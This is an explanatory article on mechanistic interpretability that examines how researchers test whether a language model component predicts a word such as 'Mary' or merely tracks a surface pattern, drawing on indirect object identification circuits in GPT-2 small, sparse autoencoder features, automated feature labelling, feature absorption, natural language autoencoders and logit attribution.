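# How researchers tell whether a language model component predicts a word or only tracks a surface pattern

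## What it means for a component to predict a name

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every word that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain those scores by what each part of the network responds to, what it adds, and how the parts combine. A part that becomes active just before the model writes "Mary" does not necessarily predict "Mary", though researchers often label it that way. It may instead lower the name's score, or respond to a phrase that happens to come before names.

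"Component" here means any part of the model whose role someone wants to interpret, such as an attention head, a neuron or a feature.

### From text to a score for each word

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer adds to this vector. Attention heads move information between positions. A head assigns a weight to each earlier position, then adds transformed copies of the information there to the current position's stream in proportion to those weights. Neurons work within a single position. Each neuron has an activation, which is a number that depends on the input, and a fixed output direction, which it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation.

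Because the parts only add, the final vector is a sum of everything they wrote. The unembedding, a matrix with one direction for each token in the vocabulary, turns this vector into scores called logits. Leaving aside a rescaling step just before the end, a component $c$ that writes the vector $o_c$ contributes

$$\langle W_U[t],\, o_c\rangle$$

to the logit of token $t$, where $W_U[t]$ is that token's unembedding direction. If the product is positive for "Mary", the component pushes "Mary" up. If it is negative, the component pushes "Mary" down. A last step turns the logits into probabilities.

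Heads and neurons make awkward units of explanation because many of them do several unrelated jobs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that about 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small have more than one role. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. The items are called features. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, feature $i$ has the activation

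$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

and the SAE rebuilds the vector $x$ as a constant plus the sum of $f_i(x)\,W^{dec}_i$ over all features. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The largest of their dictionaries had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were on at any one token. The rebuilt vector is an approximation: it explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

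Each feature has two vectors in the formula. The encoder vector determines when the feature fires, and the decoder vector determines what it then contributes. The two need not concern the same thing. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats reading and writing as separate operations for this reason, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) sorts features by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more effect on the output. A list of texts on which a feature fires is evidence only about its encoder vector.

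### The indirect object task

Most work on name prediction uses a simple task called indirect object identification (IOI). In the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and a plausible wrong one is "John", the subject, whose name appears twice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task to study GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers were still using it in 2026 because they understand its internals unusually well.

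Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", but the right name got 49% of the probability on average, with the other 51% spread over the rest of the vocabulary. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%, which isn't comparable with the 99.3% because that figure only compares two names.

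A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced a process close to this through 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Three of the classes (duplicate token heads, induction heads and previous token heads) detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. The other four act at the final "to", where the model produces its answer.

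S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, numbered by layer and then head) attend to the second "John" and write a signal that makes later heads attend less to that name, which helps the model predict "Mary". The signal carries both the identity and the position of the repeated name, and the position part has the larger effect.

Those later heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, are the name movers. They attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the final position. To check whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's output matrices and then the unembedding, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

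Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, look at the same names and write in the opposite direction, so they lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge its bets. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, later found a more specific job for 10.7. When earlier layers already favour a word that occurs in the text, the head looks back at that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", an earlier part of the model proposes "love" again, and the head pushes "love" down, which leaves room for "war". This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. The head has no special concern with names; in the IOI task the copied word merely happens to be one. (Some neurons in late layers suppress words too.)

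Wang and colleagues discovered backup name movers by accident. They disabled all three name movers and expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now copying the name, and the team picked out the eight with the largest effect. It is still unclear whether "backup" is the right word. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components which seem to step in after a removal were already working in the opposite direction in the intact model, so the removal only releases that opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the IOI circuit fit this pattern. This explanation fits the negative heads well, but McDougall and colleagues also found backup heads with no large negative effect beforehand, and concluded that these work by a different mechanism.

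The circuit is a partial account of one model. With every other head disabled, it still reaches 87% of the full logit difference, but researchers looking for gaps found large ones. The heads' roles also don't carry over unchanged to other models. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters and found in each a head that attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit directly. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads get a similar result through attention. A head that suppresses a name can therefore help or hurt the right answer, depending on which name it suppresses.

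### A feature that fires before "Mary"

Suppose someone trains an SAE on a late layer of GPT-2 small and finds a feature that is inactive on most text. On IOI prompts, it fires at the final "to" when the next word is "Mary". At least six explanations fit these observations, though the obvious label is "predicts Mary".

1. The feature raises the logit of "Mary" directly. Its output direction points along the unembedding direction for "Mary", much as a name mover's output does.
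2. The feature raises the logit of "Mary" through later components. It might change where later heads look, as the S-inhibition heads do, while its own output points towards no name at all.
3. The feature lowers the logit of "Mary". Head 10.7 is most active when the model is already about to repeat a word, so a suppressor and a promoter can fire at the same moments.
4. The feature records that "Mary" occurred earlier in the text. It would go on firing in a sentence that mentions Mary and then moves on to something else.
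5. The feature responds to wording that usually precedes names, such as "gave a drink to". It would fire just as well before "the dog".
6. The feature carries information about "Mary" that nothing downstream reads. A researcher can recover the name from it, but the model's output doesn't depend on it.

The second explanation is easy to miss. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* notes that a feature can have a precise role in routing attention without matching any recognisable token on its input or output side. Automated searches have the same difficulty with heads. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a common scoring method, which estimates each connection's importance separately, scores the S-inhibition heads low and drops them when it has to return a small circuit, although the task depends on them.

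A known feature makes the fifth explanation more plausible. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) mentions a feature in a published dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B that activates on every token after a punctuation mark. A feature tied to "gave" followed by "to" would be no more unusual, and it would look like a name feature if researchers tested it only on IOI prompts.

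Several of the six explanations can be true together. Explanations 4 and 5 describe what activates the feature (an earlier "Mary" or the phrase "gave a drink to"), while 1, 2 and 3 describe what the feature does once active (1 and 2 raise the name's logit, and 3 lowers it). A feature might activate because "Mary" occurred earlier and then raise the logit of "Mary", which is roughly how a name mover works. It might instead respond to "gave a drink to" and slightly raise the logit of every common name. Only the sixth explanation rules out any effect on the name.

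Ordinary IOI prompts cannot show whether a component predicts a name or only tracks a surface pattern, however many a researcher collects. In every prompt whose answer is "Mary", the name has already appeared, the text ends with a phrase like "gave a drink to", and the model is about to predict "Mary". What triggers the feature and what the feature does afterwards therefore always occur together.

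### When a component represents something

The six explanations raise a more general question about when a component can be said to represent the coming name. Machine learning researchers often call any internal state of a model a "representation", which makes the claim that a component represents the name trivial. Philosophers of cognitive science require more, and *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions they widely accept into tests for language models. The activations must carry information about the property (here, the coming name), the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

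Information has a standard measure. If $Z$ is the property (say, which name comes next) and $h$ is the activation, the mutual information is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

that is, the uncertainty about $Z$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $h$ is known. Researchers seldom compute it directly. They train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the property off the activations, and if the probe does well on fresh examples, the information must be there.

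A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed particular grammatical information from a model's activations and found that how easily a probe could decode it was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) likewise argues that an SAE feature's selective firing for one name is a correlation by construction, and can't show whether the network uses the feature or only represents it. Explanation 6 describes a feature that the network represents but doesn't use.

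Harding's test for use is to reduce the information about $Z$ in the activation, leave everything else in it alone, and see whether the output gets worse. Leaving everything else alone is hard because one activation can carry information about many properties at once. An edit meant to erase the name might also damage information about the sentence's grammar, and that damage could be what makes the output worse.

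The third condition, misrepresentation, is the contested one. Harding argues that if using information explains a model's successes, misusing it should explain some of its failures. Misrepresentation differs from having no representation because the activations carry information about the property in general, but on this input the rest of the model uses them as if they indicated the wrong value. If correcting the activations also corrects the model's output, that is evidence of misrepresentation. Millière describes an experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues on an older type of language model that sometimes chose a singular verb where the sentence needed a plural, or the reverse. When they nudged its activations towards the correct grammatical number in those cases, its accuracy improved.

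*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) keeps information and use, in a somewhat different form, but drops misrepresentation. Yetman gives the example of a driver with an accurate map of Toronto, who will get lost quite reliably if they hold it the wrong way round. A map that has only the highways right is good enough for a driver who stays on them. So accuracy alone doesn't explain success or failure, which also depends on how the system uses the representation. For Yetman, the state must play a part in the mechanism behind behaviour that holds up when circumstances vary.

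The objection seems right as a point about definitions. But the misrepresentation condition is still useful to someone studying a name feature, because they have to say in advance when the feature would be mistaken, and a label that no firing could contradict is not very informative. Suppose the feature fires on a text that mentions only "Marie". If its supposed content is "Mary occurred earlier", the firing is an error, and the researcher can check whether the model goes on to favour "Mary". The same firing may be correct if the supposed content is "this wording usually precedes a name".

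Interpretability researchers use a similar but shorter list. For each feature they discuss in detail, Templeton and colleagues try to show that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. These criteria correspond roughly to information and use. Each needs its own evidence, because a feature can meet one without meeting the other. It may activate only before "Mary" but have no effect on that token's logit, or it may raise the logit whenever someone artificially increases its activation but otherwise activate mostly on unrelated text.

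### Two meanings of "spurious"

A researcher who calls the link between a feature and a name spurious may mean that the feature's label is wrong. For example, a feature might respond to "gave a drink to" but be labeled "predicts Mary" because the researcher looked at too narrow a set of prompts. In this case the model has made no mistake, and the researcher can fix the problem with a better label. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their own interpretations may slightly misrepresent what a feature does.

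The word can also mean that the model relies on a cue that ought not to matter. Harding gives an invented example based on the known behaviour of GPT-3. Given the sentence "the doctor told the patient she was unwell" and asked who was unwell, the model answers "the patient". If "she" is replaced with "he", it answers "the doctor". If the explanation is that the model represents doctors as male, then changing the component that carries this assumption would change the answer. Researchers have removed irrelevant cues of this sort from a classifier for that reason.

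In the IOI task, GPT-2 small tells the two names apart largely by detecting which one is repeated, but repetition is only a proxy for being the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues exploited this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names occurred twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from under 1%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The heads labeled as detecting repetition do detect it, but the model relies on them even when repetition doesn't identify the subject.

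Disabling a component can help reveal that its label is wrong, because the model's prediction of the name may not change, or may change in an unexpected way. If the model relies on a bad cue, however, disabling the component can have a large effect in exactly the predicted direction. A strong effect therefore shows that the component influences the prediction, but not that the cue is sensible.

Both problems appeared in one signal inside the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads pass on information about the position of the repeated name, but they had not worked out what this "position signal" consisted of. Kissane and colleagues examined it using SAE features. The three most important features, all in layer 5, appeared to fire on a repeated name according to whether its first occurrence came before or after the word "and". To test this, they replaced the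 outputs of the two relevant attention layers at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", 93% of the logit difference remained, measured relative to deleting those outputs. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", 43% remained. The label "position" was too loose, because the signal depended largely on the word "and", which the templates always placed between the two names.

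## Evidence from the texts on which a component fires

The easiest evidence to collect about a component is a record of where it fires. A researcher runs the model over millions of tokens, stores the component's activation at each one, and looks for something the active positions have in common. A large SAE has too many features for people to do this by hand, so language models now read most of the examples.

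### How a feature gets its label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for describing features and put its cost at $200 per million features. They first collected each feature's activations over 10 million tokens of text. They then gave a second language model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and asked it for a short description. A scoring model used the description to predict where the feature fires in other passages.

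Researchers set up this last step in several ways. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for neurons, the scorer predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right place. A label can pass one test and fail another. If a feature fires on the word "to" only when a name is likely to follow, the label "the word 'to'" will do fairly well on fuzzing, because correctly placed marks fall on "to". It will do badly on detection, because most passages contain a "to", including those that don't activate the feature.

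The choice of passages affects the label too. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest passages alone gave concise, specific labels that often failed to describe the rest of the feature's activity. Sampling evenly across the whole range of activations sometimes gave labels too broad to mean much. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a compromise, giving the labeling model up to ten of the strongest passages plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. It then tests the label on up to 50 active passages from across the range, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 harder inactive ones in which a feature with a similar output direction fires. The harder passages make the test more informative, because almost any label for a "Mary" feature will rule out a page of computer code, but a vague one may not rule out a sentence that activates a "Martha" feature.

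### Why the strongest passages mislead

Suppose a researcher takes the feature that fires before "Mary" on IOI prompts and records its activity on 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The next word is "Mary" at 1,000 positions. The feature is active at 10,000 positions, which the researcher sorts by activation strength. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Activation | Positions | Next word is "Mary" | Share |
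| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest 1% | 100 | 95 | 95% |
| Next 9% | 900 | 225 | 25% |
| Weakest 90% | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

Only 5% of the feature's firings come before "Mary", so its precision as a predictor of that name is 5%. Its recall is 50%, because it fires before 500 of the name's 1,000 occurrences. Counting only the strongest 1% of firings raises precision to 95% but lowers recall to 9.5%. Because nearly all of the strongest firings come before "Mary", anyone who reads only the top hundred passages will label the feature "predicts Mary".

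If most of the other firings follow phrases like "gave it to" or "a letter to", a better label would be "wording that often precedes a person's name". The firings are still associated with "Mary". The name follows only one token in 10,000 in this text, so even the weakest firings precede it 200 times as often as chance would predict.

A feature writes to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so each weak firing adds little, but there are enough of them to matter. If the average activations in the three groups are 20, 6 and 1, the weakest group supplies 55% of the feature's total activation and the strongest supplies 12%. Firings before "Mary" account for about 21% of the total.

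### One neuron, several apparent meanings

The passages that activate a component most strongly also depend on which texts a researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older language model that researchers often use to turn sentences into vectors. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 asked what particular songs meant. Among 58,645 passages from a question-answering dataset built on Wikipedia, those that most activated the same neuron described events and opened with a date. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, those that most activated it described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

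Many other neurons behaved the same way. Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth collection of 203,736 random Wikipedia sentences and had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. They also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction in BERT's activation space. Across the four collections, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

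The results for random directions are the most worrying, because nobody would claim that a random direction stands for song titles or battles. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten furthest out in any direction are likely to resemble one another, whatever the direction encodes. The four collections also occupy mostly separate regions, so the furthest sentences differ in kind between collections. Some of the patterns probably came from the annotators, who varied a lot in how readily they found one. Automated scores can mislead too, since SAE features from untrained models can score well.

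More stable relationships were rare. Within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word pairs the researchers checked. This held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs.

These rates may not apply to SAE features, which are quite different from BERT's sentence vectors. But 15 IOI templates are a much narrower sample of English than any of the four collections, so a label based only on those templates deserves less trust.

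### Good scores for wrong labels

Automated scoring is supposed to catch bad labels. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether it does, using labels that Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. About 1,700 of those labels, the top 0.6%, had a simulation score of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of these at random.

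In their observational mode, Huang and colleagues treat a label as the claim that a neuron fires on everything the label covers and nothing else. To find missed firings, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by each label and write a sentence around each. To find extra firings, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them. On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings their labels covered, and the labels covered 50% of the strings on which the neurons fired. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage above, because they treat the label as the prediction and the neuron's firing as what it predicts.

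The F1 score, which combines the two figures, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's labels did contain information. Within the sample, though, simulation scores had a correlation of only -0.1 with F1. All 300 simulation scores were high, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation.

A label can score above 0.8 and be this inaccurate because Bills and colleagues computed each score on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongest passages all contain "2000", so the error shows up only if one of the five random passages happens to contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is about 0.5%.

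Some of the errors resemble the problem with "gave a drink to". A neuron labeled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on", and did not fire on some days of the week that did not follow "on". So it responded partly to a word that often comes before the name of a day. A neuron labeled as responding to words for minor changes fired about as strongly on words for major ones. Another, labeled as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired on Einstein but not on Stephen Hawking. Most of the extra firings had no obvious connection with the label, as one would expect if many neurons have several unrelated functions.

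The wording of the labels also makes them harder to test. More than 30% of the full set contain the phrase "related to". It isn't clear whether a neuron labelled "pizza and related food items" should fire on pasta.

Huang and colleagues' intervention mode checks whether the model uses the neuron to represent the concept in the label. For example, they run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give the neuron the value it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. They designed two tasks of this kind for each of several concepts, including numbers, verbs, places and people's names. In each task, they swapped the values of increasingly large groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels for the concept scored best. For comparison, they did the same with random neurons and with neurons whose activity best matched the relevant words.

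On most tasks, the neurons with the best labels had about as little effect as random ones. Number neurons had more effect than random ones, but far less than the neurons chosen for their activity. Researchers found no single neuron that could change the answer by itself on any task.

Part of the problem may be using single neurons as the unit, since swapping a whole layer's neurons did change the answers. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity best matched the target words accounted for 80% of the effect. Firing patterns therefore helped Huang and colleagues find neurons that affected the answers, when they measured those patterns on the target words. GPT-4's written summaries of the patterns were much less useful for this.

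### Features that stay silent

A list of passages on which a feature fires doesn't show where it unexpectedly fails to fire. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for these gaps without relying on labels. They studied 2,061 features from a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, a language model read passages that activate it and wrote ten similar ones. Most features fired on most of the new passages. But of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth.

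People who compared a sample of the failures with a feature's real examples rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable, close to the 83% for real examples, so the new passages did not cause the failures. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew wider, so widening them doesn't solve the problem.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified one cause, which they named feature absorption. Training rewards an SAE for rebuilding each activation with as few active features as possible. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE with one feature for "short" and another for "starts with S" would need to activate both. Together they would write $s + w$, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ is the direction for "short". The SAE can get the same result with only one active feature if the "short" feature writes $s + w$ by itself and the general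 feature stays off. The general feature then appears to detect words that start with S, with an unexplained exception for "short".

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy setting with known features. When four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them exactly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, more general one, the SAE's latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the latent for the specific feature output the directions of both.

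Chanin and colleagues then looked for the same thing in real models, using prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". In one SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Feature 1085 fires there instead, and otherwise only on variants such as "SHORT". Its output aligns with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as closely as 6510's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Setting feature 1085 to zero on "short" hurt the model's answer far more than removing any other feature did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from 1085's output, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

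Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature does not fire at all and one other feature clearly takes its place.

The same problem is likely to arise with names. A feature for "a woman's name occurred earlier" might not fire on "Mary" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that name. A researcher who relied on the first feature alone would wrongly conclude that the model does not treat "Mary" as a woman's name. A feature's unexpected failure to fire is therefore weaker evidence against its label than unexpected firing.

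### Descriptions of activations in words

A newer method drops the list of passages and has a language model describe an activation directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt in which the activation $h$ takes the place of one token's input vector, and it writes a description $z$. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

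$$\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

where $AR(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense, so both models are first trained on summaries that Claude writes of the text leading up to each activation. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Their descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers form hypotheses about odd model behaviour, and other methods then confirmed some of these hypotheses.

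The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, and much of what they contain is false. One NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included the name of a particular chronicle that does not appear in the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a replication study from summer 2026, reports that the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 64% for claims about the theme of a text, 28% for people and other entities, and 24% for details.

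Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. In one example, the text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Someone looking for "Mary" in output like this could learn that the activation concerns a person's name, but not reliably which name.

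Better reconstruction doesn't seem to fix the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA whose training started from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. It eventually explained almost as much of the variance as a normal NLA (68% against 70%), although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

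Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the text is true. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. The results from false summaries support their argument.

Researchers can reduce the false claims to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend giving more weight to themes than to details, and more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final training phase in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying the same supervision throughout training mostly made them vague.

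Even an accurate description wouldn't answer the question about the "Mary" feature, because an NLA describes everything in the residual stream at one position and can't identify which component put a name there. It also doesn't do well on questions about causes. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a model's wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and they suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

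### What a firing record can rule out

At the final "to", GPT-2 small has access only to the text so far. A feature that fires there must be responding to something in that text that makes "Mary" likely, not to the "Mary" that comes next. A record of where the feature fires across many varied texts can help identify what it responds to.

If the feature often fires before "Mary" in texts that have not yet mentioned the name, then it does more than record an earlier "Mary". If it fires before "Mary" after many different phrasings, and does not fire after "gave a drink to" in other texts, the phrase alone doesn't explain its firing either. To draw both conclusions, researchers need texts in which the name and the phrase occur separately. If ordinary writing contains few of these, they have to construct them, for instance by inserting the suspected cue into unrelated passages.

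The record can also show whether the feature carries any information about the upcoming name. If it fires no more often and no more strongly before "Mary" than before other words, it carries no such information for later layers to use. If it does carry information, the record cannot show whether anything uses it.

Researchers also cannot tell from a firing record whether the feature raises the name's logit directly, raises it through later components, or lowers it, because the record depends only on the encoder vector. If someone reversed the sign of the decoder vector, a feature that directly promoted "Mary" would suppress it, but every activation in the record would stay the same.

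A feature can also have a clear effect on the model's output even when the texts that activate it are hard to interpret. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. They could find no simple description of the texts that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6.

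## Evidence from the direction a component writes

Reversing a feature's decoder vector would not change when the feature fires, so researchers have to examine that vector separately. The simplest way is to project it onto the unembedding direction of the word in question, which takes a single multiplication and no texts. For the feature that fires before "Mary", this projection mainly shows whether the feature raises or lowers the name's logit.

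### From a direction to a logit

A component with activation $a$ and output direction $d$ adds the vector $a\,d$ to the residual stream. Just before the unembedding, GPT-2 normalises the final vector $x$ by subtracting the average of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, $s$. Researchers usually absorb the subtraction and the step's learned weights into the unembedding directions. The logit of a token with the resulting direction $u$ is then $x \cdot u / s$ plus a constant. Because $x$ is a sum of everything the components wrote, this component's share is

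$$\frac{a\,(d \cdot u)}{s}$$

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution when they apply it to a component's output on a particular prompt. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same projection to the whole residual stream partway through the model, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Many papers also use "logit lens" for projecting a feature's direction alone.

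In an example with invented numbers, two features both have $a = 8$, and $s = 16$, so each projection counts for half its value.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection onto "Mary" | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Projection onto "John" | 2.5 | -1.0 |
| Added to the logit of "Mary" | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Added to the logit of "John" | 1.25 | -0.5 |
| Added to the logit difference | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Feature A raises the logit for "Mary" three times as much as feature B does. But probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. Feature A multiplies the odds of "Mary" against "John" by $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28, while feature B multiplies them by $e^{1}$, or 2.72. If feature A also adds about 1.5 to the logits of most other tokens, it hardly changes the probability of "Mary".

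A feature that raises every name equally scores zero on the difference between two names, even though it helps the model predict that some name comes next. Comparing "Mary" with the average token as well as with "John" can reveal this effect.

A positive difference can also come from something the name shares with many others, such as gender. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) offers a way to check this by fitting an SAE to the unembedding directions, which splits the difference between two tokens into parts that many tokens share. In one example, the prompt described a programmer who reproduced a crash and "filed a", and the model's logit lens score for "bug" was 20.37 higher than for "insect". The largest parts of that difference concerned software defects. If most of a "Mary" minus "John" difference came from a part common to women's names, the label "predicts Mary" would be too narrow.

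The formula treats $s$ as fixed, although $s$ depends on $x$ and therefore on what the component writes. The error should be small for most components, but *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron for which it matters a lot. Neuron 945 in the last layer of a GPT2-medium model has unusually large weights, yet its direct effect on the logits varies less across the vocabulary than that of any other neuron, so the projection check would suggest that it does almost nothing. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, $s$ rose sharply and the logits moved closer together. The model became less certain, but its ranking of the tokens stayed much the same.

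The direction a component writes also depends on the sign of its activation $a$. An SAE feature with a ReLU never has a negative activation, so $d$ alone determines the direction. Many recent models, including the Llama and Gemma families, have gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream, and the product can be negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that such a neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. If the vector points towards "Mary", the neuron suppresses the name whenever its activation is negative.

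### Reading the whole vocabulary

Multiplying $d$ by the full unembedding matrix gives one number for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can tell a lot about what kind of component it is from the distribution of these numbers, which two statistics summarise. If $z$ is how many standard deviations a token's number is above the average (negative if below), the skewness is the average of $z^3$ and the kurtosis is the average of $z^4$. A bell curve has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. High kurtosis means that a few tokens lie very far from the rest, and the sign of the skewness shows on which side.

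For example, a feature might add exactly 1 to the logits of 50 names in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, while its effects on the other tokens follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Across the whole vocabulary, these effects have a kurtosis of about 11 and a skewness of about 0.8. If the feature lowers the names' logits by 1 instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skewness is about -0.8.

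Gurnee and colleagues used these statistics to sort neurons. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skewness. One raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skewness, like one that lowers the logits of tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons have high variance instead. They raise the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest, for instance based on whether a token begins with a space.

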